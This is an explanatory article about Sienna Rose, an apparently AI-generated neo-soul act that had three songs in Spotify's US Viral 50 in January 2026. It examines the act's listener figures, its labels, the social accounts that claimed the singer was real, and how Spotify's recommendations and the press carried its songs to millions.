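# Sienna Rose: the AI-generated soul singer with three songs in Spotify's Viral 50

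## What Sienna Rose is and what happened

Sienna Rose is a soul and R&B act that found a large audience on Spotify around the turn of 2026. In mid-January, three of its songs, "Into the Blue", "Safe With You" and "Where Your Warmth Begins", were all in one of Spotify's Viral 50 charts, which list songs that are spreading fast. Listeners had played "Into the Blue" more than five million times by then. The act has no known concerts, and no singer has come forward as the voice on the recordings. Deezer, a French streaming service with its own detection software, flags many of the act's albums and songs as AI-generated.

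An AI-generated act is a musical act whose recordings, including the vocals, come from AI software, even if a person writes the lyrics or prompts. The act's name, face and biography form a persona that may not match any real person. Someone still controls the Spotify account, releases the music and creates the pictures (RouteNote, 2026). That person or team (the operator) remains unidentified.

### The songs and the biography

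The recordings are neo-soul, a 1990s style that combines the singing of older soul records with jazz harmony and R&B rhythm. "Into the Blue" has a sultry lead vocal that climbs into falsetto over a jazz-inspired backing, and Inquirer Plus, a Philippine site, called it "an undeniably good track". TechRadar's *We think it’s vitally important to be transparent with listeners* compared the sound to Alicia Keys, Norah Jones and the British singer Olivia Dean, while Inquirer Plus compared it to Keys and SZA. The A.V. Club's *The hottest neo-soul artist on Spotify doesn’t exist* found the production hollow and the songwriting repetitive. The Inquirer Plus and A.V. Club reviews both appeared after the suspicion of AI had become public, so neither shows how the songs sound to someone who knows nothing about them.

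The album *The Shape of Tenderness* (2025) has nine songs and lasts just under thirty minutes, according to the track list in Album Blitz's *Sienna Rose*. Eight of the songs run between 3 minutes 9 seconds and 3 minutes 25 seconds. "Where Your Warmth Begins" is sixth, among largely interchangeable titles such as "Hands That Hold Me True", "Under Your Gentle Sky", "Softest Truth" and "Closer Than Words".

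The operator described Sienna Rose on Spotify as an "anonymous" neo-soul singer with a "tender, expressive, and deeply emotional" voice. The music site Stereogum found no mention of AI in the January version of the profile. By September 2026 the biography focused on the analogue textures of 1960s soul and on themes of love, healing and vulnerability.

### From a typed prompt to Spotify

An AI song generator is an app that turns a written description into a finished recording with vocals and instruments. Suno and Udio are the best known. The user describes the style and either adds lyrics or lets the app write them. Kapwing's *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists* (2026) describes how Telisha Jones, a poet in Mississippi, makes the songs of Xania Monet, another AI-generated R&B act. Jones puts a poem into the app and asks for an R&B tempo, a soulful female voice and particular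 instruments. If the result disappoints, the user can run the request again. Willonius Hatcher, a comedian who works in the same way, told an interviewer that the job is mostly listening, rejecting and adjusting until a version works.

AI music apps are fast enough to change how much music one person can release. According to Kapwing, Suno boasted in November 2025 that its users were generating enough tracks to fill Spotify's entire catalogue every two weeks. The operator of Sienna Rose has not named any app used to make the songs. In *Our AI Song Detector confirms Sienna Rose is AI-generated music*, Handy (2026) reported that the detector had attributed five of them, including "Into the Blue", to Suno. The article appeared on the blog of Pex, which sells the detector.

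Independent musicians usually get their recordings onto streaming services through a distributor, such as RouteNote. The customer supplies the recording, cover picture, artist's name and release details. The distributor delivers them to Spotify, Deezer and other services, then passes any royalties back to the customer. The customer doesn't need a recording studio or a record contract, and can release the music under a persona's name.

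### What the chart and the listener count measure

Spotify compiles one global Viral 50 and one for each country. The charts track how fast a song is spreading, so a newcomer with a fairly small audience can rank above an established star. TechRadar was amazed that Sienna Rose had overtaken Djo, A$AP Rocky and PinkPantheress "in the Spotify charts", but this is less surprising on a viral chart, which is a poor measure of whose music people play more.

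Sienna Rose had three songs at once in the USA edition of Spotify's Viral 50. Both Stereogum and Consequence's *An AI Artist Has Three Songs in Spotify Viral 50* identified the chart as the American one on 14 January 2026, and Stereogum listed the three titles. Later accounts often dropped the country and wrote "Viral Top 50", which reads like a worldwide ranking. IBTimes UK's *Is Sienna Rose an AI Singer?* misreported the three songs in the chart as the act "topping the Viral Top 50 by Spotify three times". The A.V. Club put the songs in "the Spotify top 50", as did a widely noticed post on X the day before, but Spotify's Top 50 charts are separate rankings based on plays. TechRadar used the phrase "nearly topping" without giving a position for any song.

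The monthly listener count at the top of every Spotify artist page is the number of different accounts that played an act in the last 28 days. Someone who hears one song because Spotify put it on after a playlist ended counts as much as someone who plays an album every evening. So does someone who has read that the singer may be AI-generated and wants to check. An account drops out of the count four weeks after it last plays the act. But plays accumulate over a song's lifetime, so the play count of "Into the Blue" can keep rising while the monthly audience shrinks.

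### The releases of autumn 2025

Most of the documented catalogue appeared in a little under ten weeks. The BBC counted at least 45 tracks uploaded to streaming services between 28 September and 5 December 2025, according to a Straits Times report that The Star also ran as *Is your new favourite singer AI?*. That is about two songs every three days, and some two and a half hours of music in total if the tracks on *The Shape of Tenderness* are of typical length. "Into the Blue" dates from September, near the start of the run.

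Accounts of how many records this made differ widely. Consequence counted ten albums between September and December. VOI's *The Mystery of Sienna Rose*, an Indonesian report from 18 January, listed two singles, three EPs (short releases of a few songs) and one full album since September. Deleted releases and loose use of the word "album" probably explain most of the gap. Consequence found that whoever runs the act had removed older albums from Spotify, where the persona had earlier looked quite different, though traces of them survived on the rival service Tidal. A reporter relying on Spotify in mid-January would therefore have seen only part of the output. Forty-five tracks over ten albums would average four or five songs each, and *The Shape of Tenderness* alone has nine, so several of the ten were EPs unless there were well over 45 tracks or some songs appeared more than once.

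Sources disagree about when Sienna Rose debuted. VOI gives the date as 9 February 2024, with a single called "Light on My Skin", and The Star also reports a 2024 debut, with AI allegations ever since. Consequence traces the persona's first appearance to September 2025, and Stereogum also dates the speculation about it to 2025. A single under the name Sienna Rose may well carry a 2024 date, but that is weak evidence that the same operator was active then, because uploaders supply the release dates and artist pages sometimes mix up performers who share a name. No report describes an audience, a picture or any other activity from 2024. The traceable history begins in September 2025, and the earlier single on the profile remains unexplained.

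### The rise in January and the fall by September

Public attention came within a few days. On 12 January 2026 the singer and actress Selena Gomez used "Where Your Warmth Begins" on an Instagram post about the Golden Globe awards, and later removed it. The post on X, whose writer was "pretty sure nobody knows it's an AI artist", followed on 13 January. On 14 January Rolling Stone reported that Sienna Rose was probably not real, and Consequence and Stereogum published pieces citing that report the same day. The BBC's report of 17 January added the count of 45 tracks and Deezer's explanation of how its software had recognised the music. Newspapers and websites in several countries then repeated the BBC's figures, so the same two numbers, 45 tracks and five million plays, appear nearly everywhere.

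The audience was growing while reporters wrote about it, and their figures disagree mainly because they looked on different days.

| When | Monthly listeners on Spotify | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2026 | 2.7 million | Consequence |
| 18 January 2026 | over 3.1 million | VOI |
| After 17 January 2026 | over 3.2 million | The Star |
| After 17 January 2026 | 3.6 million | TechRadar |
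| 29 January 2026 | over 4.2 million | Handy |
| September 2026 | about 438,000 | RouteNote |

The figure of "nearly three million" monthly listeners, which many articles still give for Sienna Rose, dates from mid-January and understates the peak. RouteNote's summary, that the act briefly approached four million, is also a little low if Handy read the page correctly. The peak may have come later. *The Future of Music*, an article in the student newspaper Trojan Messenger, gives almost five million monthly listeners and ten million plays for "Into the Blue". Inquirer Plus reported just over 6.5 million plays for that song in late January, so ten million would fit a date some weeks later. But the school newspaper article is undated and weak evidence, so 4.2 million remains the highest figure that can be tied to a specific day.

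Consequence predicted on 14 January that the audience would shrink as more people learned that the singer was not human. Instead, it grew for at least two weeks, by more than half. Some of the new listeners had surely come to hear what the argument was about, and a single play kept each of them in the count for 28 days. But curiosity about the argument cannot explain the first 2.7 million listeners, because the 28-day window for that number opened in mid-December and all but its last few days came before Gomez's post and the press reports. Most of those listeners presumably didn't know there was any question about whether the singer was human.

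By September, Sienna Rose had lost about nine-tenths of its peak audience. This eventually matched the prediction, but the figures don't show why the audience fell. Listeners may have left because of what they learned, the songs may have lost popularity as viral songs usually do, or Spotify may have changed what it recommended. The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated rock band that drew similar attention in the summer of 2025, also lost most of its audience, falling from about a million monthly listeners, as reported by Trojan Messenger, to 123,007, as reported by Kapwing. Sienna Rose still had more than three times that number, a substantial following for an act with no known concerts and no identified singer.

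## Who or what is behind the act

There are three separate questions about Sienna Rose: whether a real woman sings on the records, who makes them, and who releases them and collects the money. Answering one doesn't settle the others. A real singer who avoids cameras could use a generated picture, so a fake face doesn't prove that the voice is fake. Even if the voice were known to come from software, that wouldn't show who receives the royalties.

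The recordings are the least mysterious part. The Pex detector attributed all five songs that Handy tested to Suno, but it assessed each song as a whole and gave no separate result for the voice. A person could therefore have written the words, or even sung the whole song before Suno replaced the voice. Two producers on a label linked to Sienna Rose say they made a hit that way.

### One name, three faces

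The woman in the pictures has changed at least twice. According to Consequence, Sienna Rose began in September 2025 as a pale redhead with an acoustic guitar and soon became a brunette. The act went viral only after the woman changed again, to a Black R&B singer, and that change later drew accusations of exploiting Black women singers.

None of the reports names the older albums that the operator deleted from Spotify and that left traces on Tidal, but track counts give a rough idea of how much music is gone. Geo News' *Who's Sienna Rose?* lists four soul releases with 33 songs in total: the six-track *Velvet Embrace* in September, an eight-track record in October, the nine-track *The Shape of Tenderness* in November and the ten-track *Honey on the Moon* in December. *Sienna Rose and the Growing Conversation Around AI Artists*, a commentary by the music distributor iMusician, counted 36 tracks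 in all, so the other three may be singles. The BBC had counted at least 45, so nine or more had probably disappeared by the time iMusician looked.

If *Velvet Embrace* came out in September, the redhead and the soul singer appeared within the same month. According to Headphonesty's *A Breakout Pop Artist Went Viral With 2.7 Million Fans* (2026), the operator erased the white version when it failed to gain traction. That may be right, but the article gives no listening figures for the earlier version, and a few weeks is a short trial for a new singer, though long enough for someone who can generate an album in a day. The operator may instead have used several faces at once and kept the one whose songs people played.

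Consequence's account, that a single operator changed the face and deleted the old albums, is more likely than the alternative, that Tidal combined the albums of two performers called Sienna Rose on one page. If the redhead were a different performer, her albums should still be on Spotify under a separate page, and none of the reports mentions one.

### Broke and Nostalgic Records

Sienna Rose's releases trace back to two record labels. According to Headphonesty, Rolling Stone linked several of the songs to Broke, an American independent label. The other label, Nostalgic Records, lists Sienna Rose as "London-based" and "a storyteller of the heart". The BBC contacted both companies. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper that followed up the BBC's story, reported that neither had explained who the singer was, and no later explanation is known.

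Of the two, only Nostalgic Records is known to describe Sienna Rose as one of its artists, and its wording is the act's own publicity. Album Blitz has a longer biography that ends with the same phrase, "storyteller of the heart", which Geo News also quotes from the synopsis of *Honey on the Moon*. The A.V. Club quoted another passage from this biography as an obvious product of ChatGPT. Whoever wrote the text, it has been copied from place to place, so its appearance on a label's website is not independent evidence of a singer in London.

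The biography calls *Velvet Embrace* the "debut project", which leaves out the redhead's albums and "Light on My Skin", the single that VOI dates to February 2024. It describes a singer whose career began with the soul records.

The label Broke is named on several songs, which suggests that it releases them and may share in the income, but doesn't show that anyone there generated them. A label named on a song may own the recording, may have licensed it from the maker after it began to spread, or may only market it for a share of the income.

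The public doesn't know who operates the act, but some people in the business presumably do. If the credits are genuine, Broke and Nostalgic Records each made an agreement with someone, and a distributor needs an account to pay. However, the name on the contract could be a company's.

### Haven and "I Run"

Broke's dealings with another act help show what its credit might mean. Haven is a British dance project by the producers Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue. Its song "I Run" had millions of plays on TikTok before its official release on 10 October 2025, and many listeners thought they were hearing the British singer Jorja Smith. Smith posted a video saying the voice wasn't hers, according to The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025).

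Reports about Sienna Rose often reduce a dispute between Haven and Jorja Smith's label, FAMM, to a single accusation. Headphonesty, for example, writes that Haven used Smith's voice without permission. This is close to FAMM's allegation, but Haven disputes it. Walker says he sang the part himself and then had Suno turn the recording into a female voice. He and Donaghue say they asked the app for "soulful vocal samples" and never mentioned Smith, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith’s label FAMM seeks share of royalties*. FAMM says Walker used AI to make his voice sound like Smith's. It also believes AI wrote the lyrics and melody after training on Smith's songs.

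Both accounts could be partly true. Complete Music Update's *Creators are collateral damage in AI race* suggests that Suno may have produced a voice like Smith's in response to the words "soulful" and "female", whether or not Walker wanted one. The resemblance could also be a coincidence. Haven's marketing is harder to defend. Haven used the hashtag #jorjasmith in its posts and never denied in its videos that Smith was singing. A spokesperson told Billboard that Haven was "just embracing that it does sound like her".

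FAMM sent takedown notices, and streaming services and TikTok removed the song around 14 November, as it was about to enter the British and American charts. Haven then re-recorded it with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon. The new version entered the UK Top 40 within weeks and later reached the Top 10. FAMM says this version also infringes Smith's rights, and it wants a share of the royalties.

Mixmag's *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'* names Isekai, Broke and AAO as the labels on the re-recorded version. FAMM accused all three of relying on public confusion about the voice. It also claimed that the original had been released through four different distributors to get around takedowns. With that many companies involved, nobody could have worked out who made the song from the credits alone, and the public knows only because Walker and Donaghue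 gave their names.

Broke publicly defended "I Run", asserting that Haven owned the copyright, and tried to get the recording back on streaming services, according to Beck in *The music industry is getting used to AI*. Brandon De Oliveira, a co-founder of Broke, told the newspaper that the label was "still a little bit in the dark". By Broke's account, the producers made and owned the song, and the label worked on their behalf. If the arrangement with Sienna Rose is similar, the operator is an outside producer who owns the recordings and shares some of the income with Broke. This is a guess based on one other act, but it fits the known facts better than the idea that the label invented the singer.

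The connection also makes Broke's silence about Sienna Rose notable, because De Oliveira gave an interview about an AI-assisted record during a legal dispute. Haven, though, had two producers he could publicly support. The label may have promised Sienna Rose's operator anonymity, or it may have a smaller role than the credits suggest.

### Let Babylon Burn

The only published theory about a particular creator comes from The Sun, a British tabloid. Geo News reports The Sun's claim that the person behind Sienna Rose is believed to also be behind Let Babylon Burn, a reggae act with 756,000 monthly Spotify listeners. Geo News calls the act "Babylon Burn" and gives no reason for the belief.

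The two acts are at least connected. Stereogum found Let Babylon Burn on *Honey on the Moon*, Sienna Rose's December album. Stereogum's article also calls the album *Honey on the Money*, and that title has spread, but it looks like a slip, since Geo News also uses *Honey on the Moon*. Let Babylon Burn's Spotify biography describes an independent artist from Norway who combines "self-written lyrics" and acoustic music with "AI-enhanced creativity".

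If the same person ran both acts, one would expect a joint album. Crediting a second artist normally puts a record on that artist's page too, so the operator could have used an established reggae audience to introduce a new soul singer. RouteNote points out that a producer with these tools could run several virtual performers in different genres, since a new one costs so little to try. The three faces of Sienna Rose already suggest an operator who works this way.

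But strangers often make records together, and two people who generate music with the same app could easily have met online. They could also share a label or a manager. Let Babylon Burn's publicity mentions AI and Norway, while Sienna Rose's profile in January didn't mention AI and the label placed the act in London. A single creator could have made up these locations, so the difference doesn't rule out the theory, but it doesn't support it either. The album is good evidence that the two operators, if there are two, were in contact, but weak evidence that they are one person. Matching payment details or a shared distributor account would be much stronger evidence, and neither Geo News nor Stereogum mentions any.

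Geo News also repeats a name the British press gave for the person behind the Spotify act, with no further details. No other report has confirmed it. The name may be a pseudonym or belong to someone with a minor role, so it would be unfair to treat its owner as the operator on this evidence.

### The accounts that said the singer was real

While reporters were looking for the singer, accounts called @siennarosely on TikTok and Instagram posted videos of what seemed to be her, a young Black woman lip-syncing to the songs. In one, the woman answered the rumours with the words "I feel real". Another showed her as a guest on an unnamed podcast. The accounts also posted a picture of the singer as a child, an apparent acoustic performance and captions about concerts, one of which said that a tour might follow in 2026.

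These accounts had a small following for such a popular act. TechRadar found 3,867 followers on TikTok when Sienna Rose had 3.6 million monthly listeners on Spotify, although one TikTok video had 2.3 million views. The accounts may have had few followers because they were new. iMusician wrote that the act's first traces on social media were only two weeks old. The act apparently had no social media presence until the argument about AI, when its songs had already been spreading for months.

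The accounts also kept changing. The video with "I feel real" disappeared from Instagram before iMusician published its article. Headphonesty found that the photos had gone from the Instagram page and only videos remained. Lainey Gossip's *Is new artist Sienna Rose real or AI* described the page as deactivated. The two reports probably describe the page on different days. Some users complained that the account was deleting comments that called the singer AI-generated.

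Visual flaws persuaded many viewers that the videos were made with AI. Several TikTok users also claimed to have found the original footage, which showed a different woman. iMusician explains the technique they suspected, known as body puppetry or full-body reenactment. The software transfers a person's movements from an existing video to an artificial figure and rebuilds the background around it. The movement can look convincing because it comes from a real person. iMusician treats the TikTok users' claim as unverified. If it is correct, somebody made the videos from an unrelated woman's clips, and her existence is not evidence that Sienna Rose is a real singer.

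It is still unclear who ran the accounts. The operator had a motive, since appearing to be a living singer would have countered the bad press. But anyone can register a name that resembles a famous one, put a song from TikTok's library under a generated video and collect the views. VOI noted a blue check mark on the Spotify profile. At the time, the mark showed that someone had claimed the page, and Spotify did not require proof of a human singer to award it. None of the reports describes a link from that profile to @siennarosely, or a label vouching for the accounts. An unreleased song would have been good evidence that the accounts belonged to the operator. They may be the operator's attempt at damage control or an impostor's joke, and critics who cite them as the operator's lies are assuming that the operator ran them.

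### A real singer under another name

The word "anonymous" in the Spotify biography raises the possibility that Sienna Rose is a shy woman using a pseudonym, and some of the usual objections are weaker than they sound. Headphonesty writes of the 45 tracks that "no human produces that fast", but musicians can save up recordings and release them together. Anonymity and so many releases are unusual, but Sault, a British soul group that has mostly kept its members out of sight, put out five albums on one day in 2022.

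Lainey Gossip asks where the people who know Sienna Rose are. Nobody has come forward to say they went to school with her or saw her perform locally. This is strong evidence against the woman in the videos being real, because millions of people have seen her face. It is weaker evidence against a real singer using an artificial face, because old schoolfriends would have only the voice to recognize. But such a singer would still have worked with somebody, and Headphonesty found no collaborator willing to speak on the record.

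The results from AI-detection tools also count against the pseudonym theory. If a woman sang the songs in the ordinary way, Deezer's system is wrong about most of the albums and Pex's detector is wrong about all five songs. A single error would be easy to believe, but it is much harder to believe that two companies' tools repeatedly made the same mistake about a singer whom nobody has met and whose face keeps changing.

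TechRadar mentions a milder theory, held by some listeners, that Sienna Rose is a real person who uses AI to make music. This is hard to rule out. The operator could be a woman, and could be writing lyrics for Suno to sing, as Telisha Jones does for Xania Monet, or singing first, as Walker says he did. But listeners would still be hearing the software's voice, and the person behind it would be closer to a songwriter or producer than to the singer in the pictures.

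Someone like that might have reasons to stay hidden. Jones gave television interviews about Xania Monet and faced anger from established singers, and Lainey Gossip suggests that Sienna Rose's operator kept quiet to avoid the same treatment. A woman who really sang the songs would have had reason to come forward. In January she had millions of listeners, newspapers in several countries were asking for her, and a single live performance could have done much to answer the accusations. In September 2026, RouteNote still knew of no live performance.

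## How the songs reached millions of listeners

Sienna Rose found its first listeners without concerts or a known social media presence, and nobody has published a record of how this happened. The most likely explanation is that Spotify's automatic recommendations brought in most of the audience, and that a chart, a celebrity's Instagram post and press coverage later brought in more listeners.

### The first plays

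The operator released at least 45 tracks in ten weeks, which gave the act many chances to be noticed. One success could help the rest because, according to Spotify's guide to recommendations, the service may suggest more songs by an artist someone has listened to.

Spotify also has some information about a song before anyone plays it. The guide, which the company updated in March 2026, lists genre and release date among the details that help Spotify match music to listeners. The personalised playlist Release Radar offers people new releases similar to what they already play. A new neo-soul song can therefore reach some neo-soul listeners without any publicity.

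Artists and labels can make Spotify more likely to recommend a song by marking it as a priority in a programme called Discovery Mode. In return, Spotify takes a commission on the resulting streams in the parts of the app where the programme runs. No report establishes whether the operator or Broke, the label linked to several of the songs, used Discovery Mode, though it would suit an operator with dozens of songs and no advertising budget.

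Sienna Rose may also have gained listeners through other acts. The Heights, a student newspaper at Boston College, found Imani Dawn, Aurora Lane and Let Babylon Burn in the "Fans Also Like" list on Sienna Rose's profile, and its columnist took all three to be AI-generated too. Dawn and Let Babylon Burn had made music with Sienna Rose, so their fans could have found Sienna Rose through a joint release. *Honey on the Moon*, the album with Let Babylon Burn, came out in December, so it could have helped Sienna Rose grow before the January publicity but not in September or October.

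### How Spotify chooses the next song

Spotify says the most important input is a listener's "taste profile", which it builds from what the person searches for, plays, skips and saves. It also uses the person's age, language and general location, the artists they follow, and how other people behave. If a podcast is popular with a musician's fans, for example, Spotify may recommend it to someone else who likes that musician.

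The same reasoning works for songs, and engineers call it collaborative filtering. Suppose many people who play one singer also save songs by a second. The system can then recommend the second singer to the first one's other fans, even if nobody at Spotify has compared the two. The connection grows stronger when those fans listen to the end and weaker when they skip. The method doesn't require information about why the same people like both singers, or whether both are human.

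Spotify's guide doesn't mention analysing a song's sound. *Inside the Content Recommendation Engine at the Heart of Spotify*, by Scale AI, a company that sells data services to AI developers, describes the audio waveform as another input. Software can use it to estimate a song's tempo, changes in loudness and instruments. This is useful for a new song, which has no listening history. Even so, Scale AI calls users' daily actions Spotify's most important data.

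Many recommendations reach people who haven't asked for them. When an album or playlist ends, Spotify chooses more songs to play unless the listener has turned off autoplay. Someone who is cooking or working may let a quiet soul song play through without liking it much. If the system counts this as approval, inoffensive music can do nearly as well as music people love. Sienna Rose's soft, similar songs were well suited to this kind of listening.

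Spotify told the BBC that it neither promotes nor penalises music for being made with AI, so the songs competed on the same terms as everyone else's. The company has since become stricter about some uploads. In October 2026, it said it had removed 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from recommendations (Holt, 2026, *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*).

### What Olivia Dean's listeners noticed

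A TikTok user called Destiny said she discovered Sienna Rose through Spotify's recommendations, The Star reported in January. She listened to the British soul singer Olivia Dean "all the time" and had recently noticed that "when my playlists finish and Spotify recommendations play, its these AI artistes". Other social media users told similar stories about listening to Dean and Norah Jones, according to Lainey Gossip.

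One would expect autoplay to work this way. Destiny's plays of Dean become part of her taste profile. Sienna Rose's songs are in a similar genre and, by January, probably share many listeners with Dean's. When the playlist ends, autoplay plays another song that a Dean fan is unlikely to skip, and "Into the Blue" is a reasonable choice. Dean was also very popular that winter and soon won the Grammy for best new artist, so even a modest link to Dean's music could have exposed Sienna Rose to a huge number of people.

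These accounts show that Spotify recommended Sienna Rose to at least some people who hadn't looked for the act, but they don't show how often this happened. People who recognise an AI-generated act and are annoyed by it are more likely to post about it than people who heard the song in the background. A reporter can't repeat Destiny's experience, because another account would have a different listening history and get different songs. The Heights writes that many listeners found the act through Discover Weekly (Spotify's personalised weekly playlist) or similar features, but gives no source.

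The stories also leave the order of events unclear. Spotify may have introduced Dean's fans to Sienna Rose, or some fans may have found the act elsewhere, such as on TikTok, and their listening then led Spotify to recommend it to the others. Either route would have produced the same recommendation by the time people complained in January. Spotify gives artists statistics on where their streams come from, which could largely settle which came first, but neither the company nor the operator has released any for Sienna Rose.

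Deezer removes songs it identifies as fully AI-generated from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, partly to find out how many people would play them anyway. According to Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025), Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, found a huge increase in AI uploads but "no increase in real people streaming this content". That suggests an act like Sienna Rose would struggle to find an audience without recommendations. But Moussallam was speaking in August 2025, before the act's traceable history begins, and about music that was mostly spam. Comparing Sienna Rose's audiences on Spotify and Deezer would be a better test, but no report gives a figure for Deezer.

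### Glenn McDonald's criticism

Some critics blame the way streaming services now choose music. Headphonesty quotes Glenn McDonald, a former Spotify engineer, warning that platforms are moving "away from understandable algorithms with strong grounding in actual human listening" and toward AI systems that select music purely by its audio characteristics.

McDonald, an engineer, worked at Spotify until the end of 2023 under the title "data alchemist", according to RTÉ's *Data alchemy*. *Spotify's Former Data Guru Tells All* (Dalla Riva, 2024) explains that McDonald had spent a decade shaping how the service recommends music. Headphonesty doesn't give the date or occasion of McDonald's warning, or report that it was about Sienna Rose.

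If the criticism is right, it would help explain how an unknown act got started. A system based on listening can't recommend a new singer to other artists' fans until some people have played the singer's songs, but a system based on sound can do so on the first day if the recording resembles something popular. AI song generators are good at producing such recordings. The operator could release dozens of soft soul songs, and the software could recommend them to people who already liked that sound.

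The available evidence about Spotify only partly supports this. The company's guide puts people's behaviour first, as does Scale AI. The recommendations to Dean's fans don't help decide the question either, because both kinds of system would have linked the two singers by January. It would be more informative if Dean's fans had heard Sienna Rose in September, within days of the first soul releases and before the act had many listeners, but no published account is that early.

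Headphonesty goes further than McDonald, claiming without evidence that recommendation software is increasingly trained to favour music made by other machines. Software that matches sounds would favour any recording close to a popular style, including one by a human imitator. AI's advantage is that it can produce such imitations cheaply.

### How a song got into the Viral 50

Spotify said it ranked songs in its viral charts by whether their plays had recently risen, how often people shared them, and how many people had recently discovered them. Each regional chart counted only listeners in its own region. Spotify never published the exact criteria, as HipHop-N-More's *Spotify Discontinues Viral Charts; Releases Statement* (2026) points out, and its editors had no part in the ranking.

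The Top 50 ranks songs by plays alone. Suppose an established hit gets 900,000 plays every day while a new song climbs from 10,000 to 60,000. The hit would be far ahead in the Top 50, but the new song could rank above it in the Viral 50 because its plays have grown sixfold and most of its listeners have only just discovered it.

The Viral 50 favored songs with recent growth, regardless of their age. "Into the Blue" came out in September and "Where Your Warmth Begins" was on an album from November, yet both were in the American chart in mid-January, along with "Safe With You". A popular TikTok clip usually helps one song, so having three in the chart at once suggests that people were discovering the act as a whole, perhaps because Spotify played another Sienna Rose song after the first, or because listeners who liked one song opened the artist's page and tried the rest.

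Sharing is the least documented part of the songs' rise. The A.V. Club mentions strangers praising the music online, but nobody has published figures on how often people shared the songs before January. The songs' places in the Viral 50 don't show this either. Spotify has not published the chart's formula, so a song may have entered mainly by gaining new listeners, with rather little sharing.

The Viral 50 was also a playlist, so it could bring more listeners to the songs on it. People who first heard Sienna Rose there would add to the number of recent discoveries. Consequence described the chart as a former launchpad for emerging artists that had lately become a home for AI music, citing Breaking Rust, an AI-generated country act that had spent weeks there.

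Two of the songs may later have reached Spotify's Global Viral 50. iMusician reproduced a TikTok clip in which the South African outlet Newsroom ZA reported that they were on the chart when the act had 3.4 million monthly listeners. Judging by that figure, the clip seems to date from the second half of January, after the newspapers had taken up the story. No other report confirms the global placing.

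### Selena Gomez's post

Selena Gomez attended the Golden Globe awards in Beverly Hills on 11 January 2026 (Loreto, 2026, *Selena Gomez puts a gothic twist on old Hollywood*). The next day she posted photographs from the event on Instagram, with "Where Your Warmth Begins" playing over them. The post had 1.3 million likes when The A.V. Club wrote about it two days later.

On 13 January, an X user called @big_business_ pointed out that Sienna Rose was an AI artist with three songs in a Spotify chart, and that Gomez had just used one of them for a Golden Globes picture. Stereogum, which reproduced the message, noted on 14 January that the song was no longer on the Instagram post, so it had been there for about two days at most.

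"Gomez or her team", as Consequence put it, removed the song around the time people began asking whether the singer existed. Those questions were likely the reason, given the timing, but none of the reports includes a comment from Gomez or a representative. Nobody outside the team knows who picked the song or where that person first heard it. Several articles stated or implied that the act had fooled Gomez. That is probably true, since the team would have had little reason to remove the song if they had known all along that the singer was AI-generated, but it is still a guess.

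Gomez's post didn't make Sienna Rose popular. Spotify usually publishes a daily chart the following day, so the chart that the X user saw on 13 January probably covered listening up to 12 January, the day of the post. Gomez's followers had at most a few hours to affect it, and the post used only one of the three songs. The act also had 2.7 million monthly listeners by 14 January. Even if everyone who liked the photographs had played the song on Spotify, they would have been less than half of that audience.

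Gomez's post may have brought in more listeners over the next two weeks, when the monthly audience grew by about 1.5 million. But the press was writing about the act by then and Spotify was presumably still recommending the songs, so the available figures don't show how much each contributed. The later count by Inquirer Plus shows that "Into the Blue", which Gomez hadn't used, also kept gaining plays.

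Gomez's Instagram post, which used a Sienna Rose song, probably did more to attract news coverage than listeners. People had been questioning whether Rose was real since 2025, and both Stereogum and The Star credit the post with reviving the argument. A famous singer using a song by someone who might not exist was much more newsworthy than a few unfamiliar titles in a viral chart.

In 2025, the Deezer researcher Moussallam described a similar pattern, in which AI-generated acts like the Velvet Sundown get a burst of listeners when the media notice them and lose those listeners when the novelty wears off. That could describe Sienna Rose from mid-January on, but most of its audience had arrived before the press reports.

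### Whether anyone bought the plays

There is no public evidence that the operator paid for streams or used bots to play the songs automatically. Suspicion is reasonable because Deezer considers most streams of AI-generated tracks on its service fraudulent, but that finding covers AI music in general. Deezer's published statements about Sienna Rose concern how the recordings were made, and none accuses the operator of faking the audience.

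Spotify retired its viral charts, including the Viral 50, in May 2026, saying it wanted to focus on features that "best reflect how listeners engage with music today". HipHop-N-More suggested that AI songs and artificial streams might be the real reason. RouteNote's *Spotify pulls the plug on Viral Charts*, drawing on a report in Billboard, explained that the charts were easier to manipulate than a ranking by plays, since coordinated activity or a sudden burst from bots could push a song up. Spotify now directs listeners to Viral Hits, a playlist controlled by its editors with more than 8.3 million followers, according to Radio Facts' *Spotify Retires Viral Charts, Pushes Users to Viral Hits Playlist*. None of the three sites accuses Sienna Rose of manipulation.

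The known numbers look more like a large, casual audience than a small group of bots replaying the songs. In mid-January, the act's biggest song, "Into the Blue", had a little over five million total plays, and the act had around three million monthly listeners. That is fewer than two plays of the song per listener. A fraudster who wanted royalties could earn the same amount with far fewer accounts by replaying the songs. But someone who wanted the act to look popular might spread the plays across many accounts, so the ratio doesn't rule out fraud.

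Fake plays could also have helped early on without noticeably changing these totals. A few thousand streams bought in October might have been enough to get Spotify's system to recommend the songs to real people, who then kept listening. Spotify could best detect this, because it can see which accounts played the songs and how they behaved. It excludes some streams from its charts, but it hasn't announced any action against Sienna Rose for artificial streaming, and RouteNote found the profile still online in September 2026.

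## How listeners and reporters concluded the singer was not real

Some listeners suspected in 2025 that Sienna Rose was AI-generated, but the press did not take up the question until mid-January 2026. Reporters relied mainly on Deezer's detection software and on what they could find out about the act. The sound of the songs played a smaller part, perhaps because people are poor at recognising AI music by ear, as listening experiments suggest.

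### The first suspicions and the press reports

Nobody has identified the first person to notice. Stereogum and The Star disagree about whether the speculation began in 2025 or 2024, and neither cites an early post. IBTimes UK quotes a Reddit user who became suspicious after learning that another act, Moon Soul, was AI-generated. The user thought the cover pictures looked like AI and some vocals sounded robotic. The quotation is undated, so it could come from 2025 or the January argument.

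Rolling Stone reported the suspicion on 14 January. Deezer confirmed to the magazine that its software had flagged many of the albums and songs, so the first major report already had evidence that didn't depend on listeners' judgment. Stereogum checked Deezer the same day and found a warning on only one album, *Honey on the Moon*. Headphonesty later found warnings on all the albums.

Consequence added that the persona had used three different faces and that albums had been deleted. This made the theory of a shy singer much harder to defend, since avoiding publicity doesn't usually explain a change of face. On 16 January The Times concluded that Sienna Rose "in all probability" did not exist. It quoted the composer Michael Price, who found the act "sickening", and the former Spotify engineer Glenn McDonald. Both worried about what the act meant for musicians, but neither offered new evidence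 about who was singing.

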